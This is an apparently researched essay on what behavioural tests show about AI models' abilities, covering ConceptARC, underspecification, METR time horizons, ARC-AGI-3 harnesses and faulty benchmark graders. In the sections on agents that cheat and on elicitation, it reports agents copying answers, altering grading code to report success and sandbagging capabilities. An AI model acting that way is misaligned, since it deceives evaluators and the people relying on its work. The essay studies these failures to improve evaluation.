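Researchers can also ask a model for its method. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in which every task is built around a basic idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to three models that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. They compared these rules with rules people had written in an earlier study.

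In one task, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two, which fits the examples only by coincidence. The models received each grid as an array of digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on, but these codes were meant to be arbitrary.

With medium reasoning effort and the ability to run code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people managed. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Mitchell, who worked on the study, says the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%.

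The 90% figure for humans is less certain than it seems because it leaves out about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. Beger and colleagues could not classify these rules, usually because they were unclear or missing. If all of them were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since people's clear rules were rarely unintended, but the true gap between people and o3 could well be smaller than twenty points.

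People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no colour numbers to mislead them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would fall for the same patterns. They dispute a narrower claim, that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction, and their evidence against it is strong. A rule that depends on the colour codes will fail when the codes change, even if it has always worked before.

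The scores could also understate how often a model found the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

### Is a stated rule evidence of the process?

All of this assumes that a model's stated rule is related to how it made the grid. Beger and colleagues found that in over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid was the one the stated rule would produce. This was also true of incorrect grids, which is stronger evidence, because if a model had made its grid some other way and then added a plausible rule, that rule would often not have produced the same mistakes.

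But a rule can match a grid without having produced it, since many rules give the same result on a single grid. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found a clear mismatch between its computation and its explanation. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so nobody could have found the explanation wrong from the answer alone. People also misreport how they reach their judgements, so the rules people gave in the ConceptARC study have the same weakness.

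The rules that models stated also varied between attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times on each model, a model's rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare. The data therefore show at most that models often state rules of this kind, not that Gemini solves a particular puzzle by sorting colour numbers.

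An evaluator can make better use of a stated rule by testing what it predicts. If Gemini really sorts shapes by size and colour number, recolouring the shapes should sometimes change which ones it removes. Testing this takes many grids for each task, and ConceptARC has only three.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, removed that limit by writing each task as a small program that can generate any number of examples. They produced 1,600 new tasks, each with three worked examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%.

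If the model either had a task's rule or lacked it, and never made a mistake in applying it, it would solve all ten grids in 63% of tasks. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of tasks. The real figure is between the two. In some tasks the model had probably found a rule that works only on certain grids. In others it may have found the right rule but applied it incorrectly, since a single wrong cell counts as failure.

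An experiment with a much smaller network suggests how partial rules arise. Mondorf and colleagues trained the network, called VARC, only on the worked examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks when trained on three examples per task, and in 58% when trained on 24. Many rules can fit three examples, and the network often seems to have learned one that did not fit later grids.

The researchers also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations after it had read a task's examples, and measured how close the activations for different tasks were to one another. In 73% of comparisons in a middle layer, a task was closer to one that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to one that needed a different operation. Chance would give 50%. For tasks that shared one of ConceptARC's intended concepts, the figure was 64.5%. So the network seems to group the puzzles more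 by operation than by intended concept. Mondorf and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. They did not change the activations to test whether the model relies on this grouping when it answers.

### Equal scores, different strategies

The puzzle experiments compare one model's success with what the designers intended. Older experiments compared networks with the same test score and found that they could behave very differently outside the test.

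In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies learned from the same data and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

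The researchers then used a test built to expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs of this type, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The standard data contain few such cases, so the shortcut causes few errors there, and how much each copy came to rely on it was a matter of chance.

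Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and γ is the daily recovery rate.

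Suppose the data show growth of 10% a day. This fits β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, where people stay infectious for ten days and infect two others each. It fits β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 equally well, where people stay infectious for two and a half days and infect 1.25 others each. Under the standard equations, about 15% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and about 2% in the second. More early data on the growth rate would not help a forecaster choose between them, but knowing how long patients stay infectious would.

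D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in working systems. Image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks for detecting eye disease agreed closely on images from familiar cameras, but less closely on images from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data.

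Researchers can detect underspecification by training several copies of a network and comparing them on unusual inputs. This is too expensive for the largest language models, so an evaluator usually has one copy and can't tell which of its behaviours arose by chance during training. If the developer retrains the model, the evaluator has reason to repeat the tests on unusual inputs, even if the benchmark scores stay the same.

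Both groups found the differences by observing behaviour alone, as did researchers who studied agents playing CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

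The agents still avoided the obstacles, so the training levels had been a fair test of whether they could play. But their perfect record had not shown which goal they pursued, because going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had been the same thing in all of the thousands of training levels. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in even a few per cent of those levels, which separated the two goals, the agents missed it much less often.

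### When the answers never differ

Behaviour alone was less useful in a study of networks that had learned modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 11 = 8. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues examined small networks that did this with a 59-hour clock and found two algorithms among them.

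In both algorithms, the network represents each number as a direction, like the hand of a clock. The "clock" algorithm adds the two numbers by adding their angles. This requires multiplication, since cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

In the "pizza" algorithm, the network instead averages the positions of the two hands' tips. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 6. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. On this clock, all three pairs add up to 8, and their midpoints lie on the line from 4 to 10. Each possible answer has its own line across the circle, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only has to identify the line.

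The pizza algorithm works less well when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. For 1 and 7, the midpoint is exactly at the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks compensated for this by using several circles at once. The numbers are spaced differently on each circle, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one is not nearly opposite on another.

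A 59-hour clock allows only 3,481 sums, so a tester can run them all, and networks of both kinds can get every one right. Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart mainly by examining how the networks represented numbers and how their outputs responded to small changes in those representations. The answers alone would have given no evidence of a difference, though a tester who could also see the scores a network gives each possible answer before choosing one would have had a clue, because in a pizza network those scores depend on how far apart the two numbers being added are.

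The difference between the two algorithms doesn't matter to someone who only wants sums done, but it could matter to someone who plans to alter the network or train it further, because a change that leaves one algorithm intact might damage the other.

### Orbits without gravity

Further training can reveal what a network has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the type used in language models on millions of simulated orbits. It learned to predict planets' next positions almost perfectly, including in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little more, this time to output the force acting on a planet.

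Newton's law gives that force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network whose predictions rested on this law should have needed only a few examples to learn the task, but this network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that described its force predictions and got nonsensical laws, which differed between samples of solar systems.

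Predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position without any idea of force. As with the boiler's pressure gauge, a method can have a perfect record in one setting and still lack something needed in the next.

Vafa and colleagues needed access to the network's weights to train it further, but drew their conclusion from its outputs. Their method shows how the network tends to extend what it knows to a new task. The weights might still hold some information about forces, which the extra training failed to bring out.

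### Agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools, have more ways to succeed without the intended capacity. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises what an agent can do by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. METR calculated all three from the same runs, but counted runs in which the model cheated as failures for the lowest value and as successes for the highest.

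The range is so wide partly because of how the measure works. METR fits a curve to the success rate as tasks get longer, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds on 55% of 16-hour tasks and its success rate drops by five percentage points each time the length doubles. Its horizon is 32 hours. If counting cheated runs as successes raises the rate by 15 points at every length, the horizon becomes 256 hours. METR did not consider the values for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

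How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she wants to predict usefulness, she should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is of no use to the person who assigned the job. If she wants to estimate capacity, a cheated run is poor evidence either way, because the model might have been able to do the work without cheating. Excluding such runs will inflate the model's score if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. If she is studying the model's propensities, the rate of cheating is the relevant result.

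Someone who has only a list of passes and fails can make none of these choices. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should also study the logs, which record an agent's instructions, each action it took, any reasoning it wrote down, and how its work was graded. They went through hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test models. Some agents had found the answers to security challenges on blogs. Others had copied a repair from the later history of the program they were supposed to fix, or had altered the grading code so that it reported success.

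Logs also reveal problems with results that count as genuine passes. Customer service agents sometimes refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, which found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions. In such cases the score is accurate but makes the agent seem more useful than it would be.

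Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't rely on building benchmarks that agents can't exploit, because nobody can foresee every exploit and more capable agents will probably find more. This is convincing, and designers also need logs to learn which gaps to close. Some may object that reading logs introduces errors of its own. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the methods are imperfect and don't claim that logs are enough by themselves, but they point out that studying a log costs far less than running another evaluation.

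How much the errors matter depends on the evaluator's purpose. To show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, she needs only a few confirmed cases, so she should search widely and check each hit by hand. To correct a score for cheating, she also needs to know how many cheated runs she has missed.

A log is still behavioural evidence, because it records the agent's inputs and outputs, not its activations. The reasoning an agent writes down may be as incomplete as a stated rule in ConceptARC, though a record of the files it opened is harder to dispute. If the log shows that an agent copied its repair from the program's history, the pass is not evidence that it can repair programs. To find out whether it can, the evaluator has to delete the history and run the task again.

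## What does failing a test show about a neural network?

Suppose the evaluator deletes the program's history and reruns the repair task, and the agent fails. She has learned that it did not repair this program on this occasion with these tools. To conclude that it can't repair such programs, she would have to know that it would also have failed with clearer instructions, better tools, more time or a fairer grader.

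Incapacity is therefore harder to establish than capacity. A tester can show that a system has a capacity by finding one suitable set of conditions in which it succeeds. To show an incapacity, the tester must establish that the system would fail under all suitable conditions, including those nobody has tried. A success must also be fair and not due to luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It has some chance of producing a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. One right answer to a four-option question is weak evidence of a capacity because it could easily be luck, but one correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is very strong evidence.

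### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A harness is the software that passes the model the state of the game, carries out the model's moves, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

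The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces a long history with a summary ("compaction"). The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning the model did.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
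|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already found a likely reason in July, when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest the same explanation.

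ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness, arguing that it compares all models on equal terms and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. The 62.7% is good evidence of how well Astra does when it has to decide for itself what to write down. But it gives little reason to think the model can't work out the games it failed, because the same model solved nearly all the games when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as the people who tried them could.

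Mixing the two harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A model can also fail a test because the grader is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a version of the SWE-bench collection of software bugs from which OpenAI had tried to remove impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

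The 59.4% of audited problems that were flawed come to about 82, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left roughly 95 problems unsolved. Faulty tests could account for most of these. Models may still have solved some of the 82 flawed problems, because a model can happen to write the one solution that a test accepts. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, since the auditors chose problems that models often failed.

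Faulty tests account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose no model can pass the flawed 16% of the benchmark. A model that solves half of the sound problems fails 58% of the benchmark, and just over a quarter of its failures are on flawed problems. A model that solves 95% of the sound problems fails about 20% of the benchmark, and about four-fifths of its failures are on flawed problems. An evaluator who wants to know what a strong model can't do therefore has to read its failures one by one.

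OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that the company has since audited it too.

### Fair comparisons

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Babies who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stare longer at an object that appears to float, as if surprised. Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that anyone who compares people with machines should make similar allowances, and he describes several ways to do so.

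Researchers can give a machine human limitations. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, then searched for changes to a photograph of a cat that would still make the networks answer "dog", much as similar changes can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. The changes they found also made the cat look more like a dog to people, and people who saw the picture only briefly tended to call it a dog.

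Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitations. Some networks label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list that has no entry for meaningless patterns. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with the network's label and one or more others from the list. People picked the network's label more often than chance.

A fair comparison of people and networks sometimes needs different test materials for each. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that networks and people see in fundamentally different ways. However, the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues used patches chosen to suit the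 networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

A language model can fail an arithmetic test because of how it receives the numbers, rather than because it cannot add. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, discuss the errors that models make when adding large numbers. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which may not line up with the thousands and millions in a long number. Splitting the digits from right to left, as people do when they write commas in a number, can greatly improve the answers.

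### An inflated human standard

When people compare neural networks with humans, they may also misjudge the humans. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accuses critics of "anthropofabulation", meaning that they score nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. Critics complain, for example, that neural networks need far too much data. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from many more examples than common sense supposes. Critics also complain that networks exploit flaws in their rewards instead of solving the problem, and he answers that people are notorious for this too.

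ARC-AGI-3 shows how easily the human standard can rise. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both may be right, because every game can have somebody who solves it even if nobody solves them all, and because the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. The standard for moves is demanding because it is the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% looks very low next to 100% but fairly close to 48%. OpenAI benefits from a lower human figure, but others can check its estimate against the logs.

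Buckner's criticism applies to claims that a machine falls short of human thinking. It matters less to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network, because she can't infer whether the model can pass a test from the fact that most people would fail it.

### When excuses run out

A defender of a model can always suggest another prompt, another tool or a fairer grader, so that no failure counts against it. Researchers should therefore test the excuse, as Hamlin tested hers about the climber's gaze. If an obstacle caused the failure, removing it should bring success, as changing the begging test into a competition did for chimpanzees. If removing it makes no difference, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people in the 1970s. Chimpanzees might fail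 to speak because of their vocal tract, so the researchers taught Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Image networks failed in a similar way. Kim and colleagues trained nine of them on simple puzzles made of outlines. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when asked whether two shapes were the same. On one such puzzle, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. The usual explanations don't apply, because blurred vision wasn't the cause, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and the task can't have depended on being human, since ducklings can do similar ones.

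Firestone accepts that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability, so he does not call this proof, but he thinks the researchers left far fewer superficial explanations for the failure. His conclusion, from 2020, concerns those types of network, not neural networks in general.

An evaluator also must not excuse a model's failure just because the model passes when given help that does the task for it. Almost any system can pass if the prompt contains the answer, so the evaluator needs a way to tell whether help lets a model show an ability or substitutes for that ability.

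### What it means for a model to try

Philosophers have often analysed "She can swim" as "She would swim if she tried". In Harding and Sharadin's version, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across many examples of the task whenever it "tries".

They say a model "tries" to do a task, meaning that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They don't mean that the model has a will. Their behavioural test is whether the output changes when someone alters the input in ways that matter to the task and stays the same when the alterations don't matter. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but writing "plus" instead of "+" should not.

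A wrong answer is evidence that a model can't add only if the model was trying to add. We can test this by changing the numbers and the wording of the question. Suppose a model answers 58 to 23 + 34, answers 59 when 23 becomes 24, and gives the same answers when the wording changes. It is trying to add and getting it wrong, which is evidence that it can't add. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every sum is not trying, so its failures are no evidence either way. Changing the numbers also exposes false successes. If the prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question, it will be right about 23 + 34 but will also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

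The evaluator runs the task under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set. Distinguishing attempts from successes also helps explain what different techniques do. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help make a model attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Safety training mostly makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often. The ability remains, so a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

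However, the behavioural test can overrate an erratic model. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 sums right however they are worded, while its answers to the other 80 change with the wording. The test counts those 80 as non-attempts, so the model has a perfect record on the remaining 20. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of examples, but their test can't by itself distinguish a model that isn't attempting the task from one that is attempting it but is easily confused. The test also works badly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. They accept that an evaluator may sometimes have to look inside the model to decide what it was doing.

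The definition is harder to defend if a model never tries. Safety training might be so effective that no prompt could make a model produce hate speech. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, but perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin could add a requirement that the model has a reasonable chance of doing whatever would lead to success. Evaluators will rarely face exactly this case, because they can know only that no prompt has worked so far.

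### Revealing an ability or creating one

Elicitation narrows the gap between what a model does in a test and what it can do. Better prompts and memory often help, as in ARC-AGI-3, and so do tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

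Evaluators therefore need to specify which system they are describing. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce harmful text, but the model can still produce it if someone runs it without the filter.

A model that fails a test under one method of elicitation may still have the ability being tested. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on models in which researchers had suppressed an ability. For one model, putting five worked examples in the prompt gave an accuracy of 58%, while fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) gave 28% or 39%, depending on the type of fine-tuning. For another, whose ability the researchers had suppressed differently, the five examples gave 27% and fine-tuning gave 55% or 58%. Because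 a model might also underperform deliberately, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) treats results from prompting as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Fine-tuning might also teach the model the ability the evaluator is looking for. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as strictly a different model, but they argue that if fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The content of the extra training matters too. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 50 chemistry questions and it then correctly answers 900 out of 1,000 questions about other parts of chemistry, it can't have learned those facts from the 50.

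Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found out when a model acquired an ability. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the generators had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did.

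The researchers then tested saved versions of the models with two other ways of eliciting the ability. They exaggerated the blue in the prompt, or they added and subtracted the components of the model's internal signals that stood for colour and size. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 training steps onwards, and neither worked before that. If the methods had supplied the ability, they should have worked on the earlier versions too, so they probably revealed something the later versions had already learned. A tester could have exaggerated the blue without access to the model's internals.

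Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces. Even after two million training steps, it did not produce women in hats when asked, but the researchers could make it do so by changing its internal signals. They caution that most of their evidence comes from tiny artificial pictures and that real concepts are more complicated.

Evaluators can use the same kind of control for fine-tuning by giving identical extra training to an earlier version of the model, or to a similar one known to lack the ability. If that model learns the task just as quickly, the training is probably creating the ability.

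Many image networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide to the object, and these networks classified the same kind of picture as a cat. The experiment shows that this type of network can learn to use shape. It does not establish Firestone's stronger conclusion that the original networks could already use shape but had never needed to.

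For a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, it may not matter whether fine-tuning creates a dangerous ability or brings out one the model already had. If anyone can produce that ability with an afternoon of fine-tuning, the developer has to plan for people who will.

### What an incapacity claim should state

"This model can't do it" is too vague to check. To support such a claim well, evaluators need to specify the model version, the task and the standard for success. They also need to describe the harness, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and any fine-tuning, and explain why users are unlikely to have a more effective setup. Finally, they need evidence that the failed outputs were real attempts and that the grader would have accepted a correct answer.

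As with Kaur's red-team campaigns, evaluators should also report how often their methods work on models known to have the ability being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and that a model without it never passes. If her methods bring out the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, a model that fails has a 9% probability of having it. If they work on only three out of ten, the probability is 41%. Researchers can check their methods on models whose abilities have been deliberately suppressed, although an ability hidden for another reason may be easier or harder to bring out.

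A claim that a network cannot do a task should name the changes that would require a new test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the weights, so a finding that the model could not play those games would have applied only to the old settings.

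## How well do test results predict behaviour in use?

An evaluator can check whether a finding holds in a new environment by predicting what the system will do there and then comparing the prediction with what happens. Researchers have done this for capacities, by predicting which tasks a model will get right, and for propensities, by predicting how often a model will misbehave.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

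An average score predicts success on a single task poorly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that score would have to give the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to make better predictions by describing what each question requires.

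The researchers wrote 18 rating scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings five people had agreed on.

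A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers take the questions at each level, leave out any that rate higher on another scale, and fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Its average score on the questions behind that estimate was 62%. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, unlike the capacities that Kearns extracted by factor analysis.

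For each model, the researchers trained a small statistical program to estimate the probability that the model will succeed on a question, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's text. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The table gives the chance that a program assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, as would predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

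| New to the program | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar kinds of question, the fine-tuned model's predictions were as accurate as those based on the ratings. On unfamiliar kinds, its accuracy fell faster, and the program that used word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. That program had probably learned which wording went with success in the benchmarks it was trained on, and the pattern didn't hold elsewhere. The ratings describe something that tasks can share even when their wording differs.

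Even so, the ratings became less useful for the models people most want to predict. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their collection had too few questions hard enough for the best models to fail, and that its 63 tasks left many combinations of demands uncovered. Both explanations are plausible, and more varied questions would test them.

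Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after *Nature* published the work, claims "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar tasks and isn't an accuracy. It means that the predictor ranks a success above a failure 88% of the time. The predictor may be right more or less often than that about whether a given answer will be correct.

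All of these forecasts were also about benchmark questions. They show that a behavioural evaluation can predict results on an unfamiliar benchmark much better than chance without any knowledge of the network's internals, but not how well it would predict success in an office, where a task may take several days and depend on other people.

### Do the best agents stay the best?

A company choosing between two agents may only need to know that the one that does better in the test will also do better at work, not the exact success rate of either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. Entrants could see a public leaderboard, and the organisers also ran a hidden evaluation.

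The measure of agreement was the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and −0.13 for the 13 compared on carrying out tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure, from −0.64 to 0.45, rules out close agreement but not a moderate relationship. The planning result is firmer, but even there the hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average.

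Rankings can also change by chance. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores between them, so many were tied. When agents are closely matched, a little luck can reorder them, and a low rank correlation is then weak evidence about whether a large lead would survive. A buyer has less reason to worry about losing a thirty-point lead than a one-point lead.

Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments. They propose that leaderboards should rank agents partly by how stable their rankings are, and describe three increasingly severe tests. The first holds back some tasks at random. The second ranks agents on one type of equipment, such as chillers, and checks the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The third rewords requests, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant detail. They would consider their concern unfounded if the rankings correlated at 0.85 or more in at least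 two of the three tests.

They also object that a single total score can hide the result a buyer cares about. In one study they collect, letting a planning model reason at length raised its clarity score from 61% to 92%, but the model retrieved data no more reliably and took 21.5% longer. The higher total would not have helped an engineer who needed the right sensor readings.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

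Automatic tests of code offer a clearer comparison, because software projects already have people who decide what to accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. Staff then examined 15 of its solutions by hand, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed would each have needed about 26 more minutes of work, roughly a third of the time a person had taken on the average task. None of the four included adequate tests, and three lacked proper documentation.

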